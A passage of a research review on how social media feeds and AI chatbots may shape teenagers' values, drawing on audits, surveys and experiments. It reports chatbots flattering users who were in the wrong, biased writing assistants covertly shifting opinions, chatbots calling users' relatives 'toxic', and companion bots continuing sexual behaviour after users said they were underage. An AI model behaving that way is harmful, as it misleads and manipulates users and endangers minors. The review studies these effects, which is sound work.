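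People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, which is the experiment's closest evidence of a change in tastes. This also changed their "Following" tab, which uses no algorithm. At the end of the experiment, it would have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the same tab would have shown people who had never switched. So someone who tried the algorithm for seven weeks and then turned it off would not get their old feed back.

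### Why switching an algorithm off may change nothing

In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues recount that this changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on polarisation. Related studies of reshared posts and of like-minded sources on Meta's platforms found no effect on attitudes either. Research on YouTube's recommendations found little evidence of filter bubbles, but one of the main studies used automated accounts instead of real viewers, so it examined what YouTube shows people and could not measure any effect on their opinions.

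The Meta experiment took an algorithm away from people who had already used it, perhaps for years. Suppose that in two women's first weeks on a platform, an algorithm moves their views by 0.12 standard deviations and leads them to follow the same ten activists. Three years later, researchers switch it off for one of them. If both women keep reading the activists, both stay at 0.12, and the algorithm appears to have no effect because the researchers find no difference between them.

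The results from X are consistent with this. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave similar answers to people who had used it all along. A 2018 experiment is also consistent with this, because people who left Facebook, and so lost both the accounts they followed and the algorithm, became less polarised.

The lopsided result on X could also have arisen because participants had chosen their original feed. The algorithm was the default, so the chronological feed attracted people willing to change a setting. They were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. The results held after adjusting for such differences. But people who like to control what they read might also react differently to an algorithmic feed, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for seven weeks,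 switch it off again for the same people, and see whether their opinions went back. Without that test, the evidence that the opinions last is indirect. And if they last only because people still follow the accounts the algorithm introduced, the algorithm is still influencing them, so this isn't yet lock-in.

Several outside experts praised the design but were cautious about how widely the result applies. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, pointed out that a seven-week study can't show what years of exposure would do. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, doubted that the algorithm had persuaded anyone directly. He thought it had amplified whatever held people's attention, which happened to be conservative in that country and year, and that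 users had then followed more of it. On a different platform, the same process could push people the other way or have nothing to do with politics.

### Would the effect be larger at 14?

The X experiment can't show whether feeds change teenagers' opinions, because its participants averaged about 50 years old, with a standard deviation of about 15 years, so few can have been under 25. Gauthier and colleagues report no results by age and say that the sample is too small to compare subgroups reliably. The anonymised data are public, but using them to compare age groups wouldn't help much. Splitting the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed into a younger and an older half would leave a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations on the difference between the halves, which is larger than the whole effect.

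Research on formative years supports conflicting predictions about whether feeds influence teenagers more than adults. If the mid-teens are as impressionable as Ghitza and colleagues' voting model implies, a feed should change a 14-year-old's opinions more than a 50-year-old's. If feeds affect all ages alike, as Jocker and colleagues found with the growing hostility between American parties, age should make little difference. A 14-year-old's opinions might even change less, because teenagers in the Swedish panel were not very interested in politics, and someone who swipes past political posts won't learn much from them.

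The half of the experiment in which people switched the algorithm on is probably the better guide to teenagers, who usually get a personalised feed the day they open their first account. But Celia Díaz Catalán, another of the experts Science Media Centre Spain consulted, noted that everyone in the study already used X regularly, so the results provide no information about new users.

### What feeds show to teenage accounts

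Researchers usually study teenagers' feeds with invented users, called sockpuppets. They open an account with a young person's date of birth, scroll in a set way and record what appears. Such studies are called audits.

In April and May 2023, a team created one of the largest sets of these accounts, with 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. The invented users were 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds struggling with their mental health, divided evenly by gender and between Black and white. Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025), in *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, analysed the 4,492 short videos the platforms recommended to these profiles. Human raters had judged whether each video was problematic for children, for example because of nudity or violence, and whether it was mentally distressing, for example because it invited viewers to compare themselves with others.

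The results depend heavily on how many raters have to agree. Xue and colleagues counted a video as problematic or distressing if even one rater thought so. By that rule, 39% of the 1,676 videos with usable captions were problematic and 50% were distressing. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the average score across the whole collection was only 0.16 for problematic and 0.17 for distressing, so a typical video troubled few of its raters.

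The distressing videos also included some that no moderator would remove. About 16% of the distressing videos showed luxurious lives, such as expensive parties and a $2,000 pizza, which Xue and colleagues think could leave young viewers feeling inadequate. The boy in the example watches similar videos. But the researchers didn't study how the videos affect anyone, and the distressing ones had fewer views and likes than the rest.

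Other audits compare recommendations by age. For *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues opened accounts for 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and watched 300 videos on each, for about 20 seconds per video. On YouTube, 15% of the videos recommended to the younger passive account were harmful by the researchers' definition, compared with about 8% for the older one. The first harmful video appeared on the younger account after about three minutes on average.

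It would be odd for a company to show more harmful material to children than to adults, and the result may be partly chance. Eltaher and colleagues used one account for each combination of platform, age and way of scrolling, so the YouTube comparison compares only two accounts. Their definition of "harmful" was broad, and at the mild end it included stand-up comedy about politics and parodies of controversial podcasters. They also chose YouTube's least restrictive parental settings, to imitate a child with inattentive parents.

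Eltaher and colleagues describe an earlier audit that is more closely related to values. Researchers posed as 13-year-old girls on five TikTok accounts. Of 600 videos, one in four promoted harmful ethnic stereotypes and one in five reinforced gender stereotypes. The researchers also looked for weight-loss content and COVID-19 misinformation, and found none.

The audits raised most often in public debate are about misogyny. For *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) set up ten blank smartphones, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts, with accounts for invented boys aged 16 or 18. On some accounts they searched for ordinary interests such as sport, gym training and video games. On others they searched for the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist groups and influencers such as Andrew Tate. On one control account per platform, they searched for nothing in particular.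 They scrolled through 400 videos on each phone.

Every account was shown content the researchers classed as toxic within 23 minutes. Over the whole experiment, this content made up 61.5% of recommendations on YouTube Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok. By the last 50 videos, it made up more than 75% on both. On TikTok, the boys' accounts used to search for sport and games were shown slightly more of it (36.6%) than those used to search for the manosphere (32.5%).

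The researchers' procedure could explain that last result. Whenever a problematic video appeared, they watched it through and liked it, on every kind of account. A real boy who liked football might have swiped past. By the end, the football account and the Tate account had both liked a long series of manosphere videos, so their feeds would be expected to look alike. The result is therefore weak evidence that TikTok leads boys to misogyny whatever their interests.

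The word "toxic" also covers several kinds of video. The largest group on both platforms was "alpha masculinity", at 32.4% of recommendations on YouTube Shorts and 12.8% on TikTok. Videos that Baker and colleagues classed as anti-feminist or misogynist made up 23.9% and 8.3%. Much of the rest was right-wing or conspiracy content. The researchers note that influencers often present such material as advice on mental health or getting rich, so a boy who only wants to resell trainers might come across it.

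In *Normalizing toxicity*, Regehr, Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten young people involved with online misogyny and used the interviews to invent four types of user, including a lonely young man and one interested in fitness and dating. For each type, a researcher watched TikTok for an hour a day for a week, playing a video to the end if it matched that user's interests, but not liking or searching for anything. The level of misogynistic content rose fourfold within five days, according to the summary by Eltaher and colleagues. But the lonely user's listed interests included stories of male victimhood and male dominance, so some of the increase came from the feed supplying what the researcher had decided to watch.

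Audits like these show that a feed responds quickly to interest, and that a teenager's stated age doesn't reliably keep such material away. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which TikTok's feed often narrowed towards an interest within 200 videos. The median user watches about 90 a day, so 200 would take a little over two days. None of this shows whether a boy believes what he watches, laughs at it or soon forgets it.

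### How far can the audits be trusted?

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits and found it surprisingly hard. One team's published code was missing essential parts, and another's was no longer available. TikTok had changed its website, about one item in four was now an advertisement, and the platform banned some of the automated accounts. The attempt took about nine months of one person's work.

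In the original audit, following an account had the strongest effect on later recommendations, and watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. When Mosnar and colleagues ran their version in early 2025, more than three years later, watching had the strongest effect. For a teenager who rarely taps anything, pausing over a video would then affect recommendations more than any choice he consciously made.

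Even the reversal is uncertain. Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts and found that most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because they had used the website instead of the phone app, so the algorithm may never have received them. The result also depended on how they measured personalisation. When they measured it by how obscure the recommended videos became, most of the personalised accounts looked no different from the controls. When they compared the videos' hashtags, watching made a difference of only one or two percentage points.

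They also ran two accounts that behaved identically, to see how much feeds differ by chance. On average, the videos shown to the two accounts had only about 10% of their hashtags in common, down from 35% in the original audit. A study that compares a single 13-year-old's account with a single 18-year-old's therefore can't safely attribute differences between their feeds to age, because the two accounts would have seen largely different videos even if they had been the same age.

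Sockpuppets are also simpler than people. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok profiles minors for advertising, acknowledges that each of its invented users had only one interest and a brand-new account. A real 15-year-old might follow football, a band and a few cousins, so each interest could have less influence on the feed. In some audits reviewed by Mosnar and colleagues, a user could reverse the narrowing of a feed by deliberately watching something else.

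### What young men actually watch

Social media companies have long objected that fake accounts don't reflect real use, as Daily Maverick (2026) reports. One answer is to study real people's viewing histories. The men's health charity Movember did this in a study described in *The Manosphere Content Classification Framework* (2026). In the study, 142 young men aged 16 to 25 from Australia, Britain and the United States shared their TikTok data. The researchers drew 2,414 videos at random from what the men had watched in the past month and sorted them by hand.

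More than half of the videos had no particular connection with masculinity. About 38% were ordinary videos aimed at men, on topics like sport, gaming and clothes. Another 4.9% fell under "masculine status", which covers dominance, hiding emotion, and wealth as a measure of a man's worth. Only 0.9%, or about 21 videos, showed open misogyny, hopelessness or dangerous behaviour.

The last two groups together come to 5.8%, far below the 34.7% that Baker and colleagues recorded on TikTok. The studies used different definitions and took place at different times, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is so wide that much of it probably arises because the sockpuppets watched and liked every such video they were shown, which few real viewers do.

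For someone who watches 90 videos a day, 5.8% is still about five videos a day, or 1,900 a year. A minority may also see far more than the average. The 142 volunteers who agreed to share their viewing history may not represent other users, particularly 14-year-olds, whom the study left out.

Movember's *Inside the manosphere* argues that young men often don't look for this material and that the algorithm takes them to it. A viewing history can't establish that, because it records what someone watched, not what the feed would have offered if he had ignored the first such video. Movember also quotes Josh Sargent, a 16-year-old British writer who was drawn in between the ages of about 12 and 14. He recalls that within a few swipes, fitness videos could give way to rigid rules about what a man must be. But by 16 he was campaigning for healthier ideas about manhood, so whatever he had absorbed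 hadn't become fixed.

### Do teenagers take on what they see?

Common Sense Media's *Boys in the Digital Wild* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 American boys aged 11 to 17 and found that three quarters regularly came across posts about subjects such as building muscle, making money and fighting. Among boys with high exposure to such posts, 41% said social media made them feel they should change how they look, compared with 9% of those with low exposure (Education Week, 2025). Boys with high exposure were also more likely to hide their emotions and avoid showing vulnerability, according to Common Sense Media's *New Report Reveals How Online Experiences Inform Adolescent Boys’ Development*.

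These are correlations, and they could run in either direction. A boy who already dislikes his body may linger on videos about muscle, and the feed will then supply more. Dolan (2025), in *Rejected and radicalized*, reports that young men who follow more "manfluencers" hold more dehumanising views of women. *Fancying the New Rich and Famous* summarises studies in which teenagers who compared themselves with celebrities tended to be more materialistic. Both of these links could also run in either direction. Much other research on teenagers and feeds concerns their mental health rather than their values.

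Surveying the same people twice gives slightly better evidence, because researchers can measure the supposed cause before the effect. Weiss, Koban and Matthes, in *A narrow gateway from misogyny to the far right*, surveyed 1,522 people in Austria and reached 1,033 of them again later. Those who had seen more sexist content the first time reported more contact with far-right content the second time. But the outcome is again what people saw, and someone's feed could move from sexism to the far right without his opinions changing.

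Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Associations Between Materialism and Problematic Smartphone Use in Adolescence*, come closer to the question because they measured something like a value in children and teenagers. They surveyed 3,029 Chinese pupils, aged about 8 to 17 at the start, in 2019, 2020 and 2021. To measure materialism, they asked how far the pupils saw owning things as a sign of success, a central goal in life and a route to happiness. This view is much the same as the boy's belief that what people earn shows what they are worth. They also asked about problematic smartphone use, meaning use that a child finds hard to control and that disrupts daily life.

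In each wave, the children with more problematic use were also more materialistic, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.51. To find out whether one led to the other, Dai and colleagues separated each child's usual level from the ups and downs around it. In simplified form, their model of materialism is

materialism at wave t = U + wₜ

wₜ = a × wₜ₋₁ + b × pₜ₋₁ + error

Here U is the child's usual level of materialism, wₜ is how far the child is above or below that level at wave t, and pₜ₋₁ is how far the child's phone use was above or below its usual level one wave earlier. If unusually heavy phone use made children more materialistic later, b would be positive.

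They found no significant effect of this kind in either direction. Children who generally struggled to control their phone use were also generally more materialistic, a strong correlation of 0.62. But when a child's use rose, that child's materialism didn't tend to rise afterward.

The value of a was about −0.09 between the first two waves and about zero between the last two, so a child who was unusually materialistic one year was no more likely to be so the next. This resembles the settled dispositions that Kiley and Vaisey found in adults. If 12-year-olds also have settled dispositions, a sudden rise in materialism at that age would usually fade, though random error in the answers would produce the same pattern.

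The null result depends partly on the choice of model. When Dai and colleagues used a more traditional model, which doesn't account for each child's usual levels of problematic phone use and materialism, each predicted the other at a later time. One version of that model fitted the data better by the standard measures. But the traditional model mixes differences between children with changes in the same child, so a lasting difference in temperament or family background can look like an effect of phones.

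The study also measured trouble with phones in general, which could come from games or messages rather than feeds. The surveys were 9 to 15 months apart, so the study would have missed an effect that came and went within a school term. A steady influence would be even harder to detect. If a feed had been pushing a boy towards materialism equally hard since before the first survey, the model would include the resulting materialism in his usual level, along with his excessive phone use.

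## Do chatbots and AI companions change what teenagers value?

A chatbot can reply to a teenager, while a feed only chooses what he sees. It can give reasons, praise him, bring up something he wrote last month and respond to his objections. When the boy in the example asks a chatbot whether university is worth the money, he can keep arguing until he gets an answer he likes, which he can't do with a video.

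A conversation can also give people words to describe themselves. The philosophical paper *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of someone who tells a chatbot about an uncomfortable conversation at work and is told she was brave to have it. She might never have called it brave, but she may now remember it that way. A friend's reply could do the same, and some users treat the software rather like a friend. In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for four months to five years. These users experienced the software's memory, constant availability and responsiveness as qualities of a relationship.

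Researchers have shown in experiments that talking or writing with a chatbot can change adults' opinions, their willingness to apologise and their choice of whom to confide in. Most of these experiments measured the change on the same day, and the longest lasted 28 days. None measured values in Schwartz's sense. There is even less research on teenagers, mainly one experiment with written transcripts and two studies of online posts.

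### Opinions picked up while writing

A chatbot can change an opinion without arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a survey about social media afterwards.

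Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with two experiments on 2,582 people. The assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions as people typed. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. They didn't notice the shift, and explaining the bias to them before or after the task didn't reduce it, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

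Both teams measured attitudes soon after people finished writing. Someone who has just written a paragraph against the death penalty may feel more committed to that view than he will next week. The researchers also made the assistants biased on purpose, so the results show the effect a slanted assistant can have but don't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are. If millions of teenagers used an assistant with the same slant, it could cause a mean-level change that correlations in panel studies miss.

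*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how the influence works. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant searched their own memory less for ideas and spent their effort judging and developing the assistant's. A 15-year-old writing about the death penalty for the first time may have few ideas of his own to recall. Keskintürk and colleagues found that 11-year-olds' political opinions were only loosely connected, which could make it easier for an assistant to supply the missing ones. But a pupil who writes an essay for a mark may also forget its argument within days.

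One hope for chatbots is that they will give young people practice in putting their views into words. A shy pupil could try out an argument on a chatbot that asks questions and points out gaps, and arrive in class with a position he can defend. But if the chatbot writes the argument, he only practises choosing between sentences he didn't write. Some teenagers recognise this difference. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, analysed 11,083 posts about AI from the Reddit forum r/teenagers, written between January 2023 and July 2026. Some of those who wrote about schoolwork described using AI only for limited help, such as correcting their language, and others objected to classmates who let it do the assignment.

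### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Chatbots can also make people surer of opinions they already hold. Training on users' ratings encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than the people did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time when the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

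Suppose the boy falls out with a friend over how to split the profit on some trainers, and asks a chatbot who was right. Cheng and colleagues tested situations like this in three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel that others had judged to be their fault, then read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with that judgment. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. The table gives the effect of flattery as a percentage of the other group's average rating.

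| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where flattery raised people's belief in being right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. Neither the style of the reply nor the label made a significant difference to these two outcomes, so reminding teenagers that they are talking to a machine may not protect them from its flattery. In the 2025 preprint of the same work, Cheng and colleagues reported a possible reason for the effect. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person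 and their perspective less often.

Some of the gap may come from criticism instead of flattery. In the imagined quarrels, the comparison group read that they were in the wrong, which would make most people less sure of themselves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a better comparison, a neutral chatbot that set out several points of view without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's point of view. In another experiment, which lasted three weeks, flattery had no detectable effect on people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong (intellectual humility).

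The two teams' results suggest that flattery affects how people see a particular quarrel more easily than it affects their general outlook, though the teams asked different questions, and someone can understand a friend's point of view and still refuse to apologise. Willingness to apologise to one friend is an intention, closer to an attitude than to a value. The boy's values would change if he came to care less about other people in general and more about getting his way. Zammit and colleagues cite evidence that repeated behaviour can change value priorities, so years of not apologising might change his. This is a guess, because the participants in all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments answered straight after the reply or conversation.

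People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the flattering one. This group was more likely than the other participants to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

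### Choosing a chatbot over a person

A teenager who finds a chatbot more understanding than his friends may start taking his problems to it first. Path dependence means that later choices depend on which experiences came first. Shi, Fang and colleagues tested for it in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), using two experiments on adults with an average age of about 41. Each person recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. A computer then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes of texting, they said which they would choose next time.

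Among people who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that even an unwanted conversation with an AI makes people more likely to choose one next time. People who had wanted a human listener but got the AI thought much better of its emotional support afterward.

Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a human stranger and found the stranger less judgmental than they had feared. Going by the group sizes in the paper, about 62% of these people had wanted the AI before the conversation, and that share fell by about 17 points afterward. Among those who talked to the AI, about 68% had already chosen it, and that share rose by only 2 or 3 points. The comparison is rough because the second question was worded a little differently from the first. Path dependence can therefore also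 shift people's preferences back toward talking to other people. A teenager who avoids confiding in anyone because he expects them to judge him never gets the experience that might change his mind.

The longer experiment, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, gives stronger evidence of a drift towards AI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. At the start and the end, 981 people said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both an AI and a human.

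| Daily topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Would choose a person, day 1 | Would choose a person, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Using a chatbot every day didn't by itself change whom people wanted to confide in. What they talked about mattered, but few of the conversations had to be about emotional support. Only about 10% mainly were in the open-ended group, against 43% in the personal group, yet the preference for AI rose nearly as much. The open-ended group's smaller drop in choosing a person could be due to chance. A boy who mostly asks about shoe prices and occasionally mentions that he is lonely is probably closest to the open-ended group.

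After a month of personal conversations, nearly three quarters of that group would still choose a person. The study measured a stated preference on the last day of use, so it can't show whether people confided in anyone less, or whether the preference faded once the daily conversations stopped. Shi and colleagues had to exclude most of the 2,539 people who enrolled, largely for missing daily tasks or surveys. Those who remained may have liked chatbots more than the average person does.

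Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether flattery from a chatbot makes people turn away from each other. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. The conversations covered matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, the flattered group was almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family, and felt almost as well understood by it. The gap in how well they felt understood was 0.13 points on the rating scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

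The flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did but enjoyed it a little less, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. The difference is small enough that an average member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than only about 58% of the flattered group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot leads people to hold their friends to a higher standard. In another of their experiments, with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that it would take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem.

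A person who is slightly less satisfied with his friends may still value friendship just as much, and he might even be disappointed because he values it more. The result matters for lock-in mainly because friends help sustain a person's values, as suggested by the earlier example of the boy whose friends trade. The adults in these experiments had decades of experience with friendship, while a 14-year-old is still learning how to confide in someone. That could make him easier to draw away from his friends, or seeing them every day at school could matter far more than 12 conversations.

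Long use also doesn't always lead to deeper reliance. The adults whom Eom and Renner interviewed described periods of more intense use, steady use and disengagement as their needs changed. Eom and Renner recruited them all from Reddit forums about AI companions, so the study probably missed people who had simply lost interest.

### How often do ordinary conversations distort people's values?

Experimenters choose topics and chatbots that are likely to produce an effect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with automated tools. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team defined values as Schwartz does and looked for conversations in which a user might make a judgment that didn't reflect their own values.

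The researchers give the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If a chatbot wrongly tells her that the land is worthless scrub, it distorts her picture of the facts. If she knows what the forest is but the conversation pressures her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above it, it distorts her value judgment. In practice, they looked for users who handed moral questions to the chatbot. In some conversations, it called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without first helping the user work out what mattered to them.

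The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, so a severe risk of distorted value judgments must have been rarer. Someone who has three conversations a day would average at most about one such conversation a year. But the risk was concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and it was higher when the user seemed vulnerable. A lonely teenager who uses a chatbot mainly to talk about friends and family could encounter it far more often than average.

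The figures measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or does next. In some transcripts, though, users who had sent messages written by the chatbot came back to say that the words weren't really theirs. These users still had a sense of their own values to compare the messages with. A 13-year-old may not yet have settled values, and may have good reason to ask someone else what is right. Sharma and colleagues note that children appropriately defer to their parents, and don't treat deference as harmful in itself.

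Users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risk appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the increase came from changes in the chatbot or from different people leaving ratings.

### What young teenagers like in a chatbot

Estimates of how many teenagers confide in chatbots vary with the wording of the question. In a survey cited by Cheng and colleagues, nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with an AI instead of with people. In another survey, cited by Zhu, 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

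Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, ran one of the few experiments with young teenagers. They recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and showed them two written conversations in which a pupil complains that classmates ignored his ideas in a group project. In one, the chatbot is warm and personal, and says it cares, is proud of the pupil and will always be there to listen. In the other, it is polite and informative, and mentions that AI has no feelings. In both, the chatbot encourages him to talk to his group again.

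Among the 253 teenagers who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the warm chatbot, 13.8% preferred the informative one and 19.4% liked both equally. Another 27 didn't want to talk to either. On a five-point scale, the teenagers rated the warm chatbot 3.62 for emotional closeness and the informative one 2.83. They also trusted the warm chatbot more, but didn't find it significantly more helpful.

The parents also preferred the warm chatbot, but less strongly than the teenagers did, with 53.4% choosing it and 28.8% choosing the informative one. The parents were choosing for their children, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that teenagers are more susceptible to warmth. A parent who would enjoy a friendly chatbot may want a more reserved one for their child.

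The teenagers who preferred the warm chatbot tended to have poorer family relationships and more anxiety. On a scale where the average young person scores 50 and most score between 40 and 60, their anxiety averaged 51.3, compared with 44.9 for those who preferred the informative one. Reading two short transcripts can't have caused that difference, so here it seems fairly clear that existing needs shaped the preference. The experiment can't show whether using such a chatbot for a year would strengthen the preference or make their family relationships worse.

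The two chatbots also differed in warmth, not just in honesty about being software. The informative one talked about what research shows and what many students feel, which is a rather cold way to answer an upset 12-year-old. A third version, both kind and open about having no feelings, would have shown whether the teenagers liked the warmth or the pretence. Kim and colleagues measured only which of two texts the teenagers preferred, minutes after they had read them.

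### Trying out an identity

Teenagers' own accounts bear more directly on values, because some describe a change in who they are. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions. An AI model had identified the posts as probably written by teenagers. When it was tested on labelled posts, about 95% of those it attributed to teenagers were labelled as theirs. The researchers paraphrase the posts to protect the people who wrote them.

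Many of the accounts describe benefits. One user tried different pronouns in a chat, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person, and realised that the gender assigned at birth didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then had the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. A third found it easier to describe panic in a written scene than to explain it to someone directly. With a chatbot, teenagers can do the exploring that Marcia described without a classmate laughing at it or remembering it later.

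The user who tried new pronouns describes finding out something that was already true. An outsider couldn't easily tell this apart from a chatbot encouraging a passing idea until it felt true, since in both cases a teenager explores, the chatbot responds warmly and the teenager becomes more certain. A chatbot that affirms everything is good for exploring, but it does little to show a teenager which roles don't suit them. Friends help with that, sometimes cruelly, by getting bored or telling the teenager to stop.

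Other users worried that the roles were changing them. One noticed that the characters they often played were affecting how they behaved and saw their own personality. Another had become more like their characters than they were comfortable with. Namvarpour and colleagues call this "identity bleed". These posts are the closest thing in this research to a report that AI changed a teenager's values, but the users described their personality and behaviour and didn't say which goals, if any, had become more important to them.

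The researchers found these posts by searching for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts can't show how common the experience is. Each post also records only one moment, so it can't show whether the resemblance faded when the writer lost interest in the app. Users also pick their characters. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) reports that some users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, play a "self-insert", a character based on themselves with fictional traits added. A shy boy who plays a confident version of himself, and grows more confident, may be becoming the person he already wanted to be. The user who felt uneasy is a different case, because the change had gone further than they wanted, but their unease shows that they could still judge the character from outside.

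Users have less control over the character they talk to. In posts quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, users attribute a chatbot's personality partly to its creator and partly to everyone else who has used it. One user blamed other people's fantasies for chatbots taking a dominant role. Some users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study reported that chatbots continued unwanted sexual behaviour after users told them to stop or said they were underage. The researchers fear that teenagers who practise relationships this way could learn to see consent as negotiable. That would be a serious and lasting change in how they treat other people, but the posts don't show whether it has happened to anyone.

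In one of the posts, a teenager wrote that the chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in experiments on randomly assigned adults. This makes it more believable that the chatbot contributed to the teenager's dissatisfaction and didn't just attract someone who was already dissatisfied.

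Posts on a general forum are less alarming than posts on forums about AI companions. In Zhu's collection from r/teenagers, the largest group of posts, 36.8%, was about everyday and social uses, such as getting advice or making something to share with friends. The share about companionship shrank over the three and a half years, but posts about AI became more common, so the number about companionship may not have fallen. Some teenagers did confide in chatbots, including one who asked why a robot understood them better than their friends and family did.

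Another had repeatedly gone to ChatGPT and Gemini for emotional support and felt praised and appreciated, then decided that it was "just artificial connection" and like talking to a mirror. One adult whom Eom and Renner interviewed meant the same comparison as praise, calling AI a more accurate mirror than a therapist. If chatbots mostly reflect what people bring to them, they are more likely to keep repeating the values a teenager had when he started using them than to give him new ones. For the boy who told his chatbot at 14 that he wanted to work for himself, that would be closer to reward lock-in than to persuasion.

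## When is it wrong for a system to shape a young person's values?

Everyone who raises, teaches or befriends a child influences what that child cares about. The boy's uncle may have told him for years that a man should earn his own living, and few people would say the uncle had wronged him. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Joseph Millum (2014) points out that most people would criticise parents who neglected to shape their child's morals. So if a feed wrongs the boy by making him care more about money, it can't be merely because the feed influenced his values.

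Parents and companies owe a child different things. Noggle, in *Special Agents*, observes that parental authority would count as oppression if anyone exercised it over adults, so it needs a justification. It also comes with a duty to promote the child's interests and protect the child's rights. A company that sells advertising between a teenager's videos has some of a parent's influence without having taken on that duty. This is a reason to trust its influence less, but someone still has to judge whether any particular change in the teenager is bad.

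### Whose judgement counts?

Suppose a boy has no view on money at 14, then learns from his feed that what people earn shows what they are worth. At 30 he may be certain of this and glad that he learned it early. We can't know whether he would have found the belief ugly if he had grown up without the feed.

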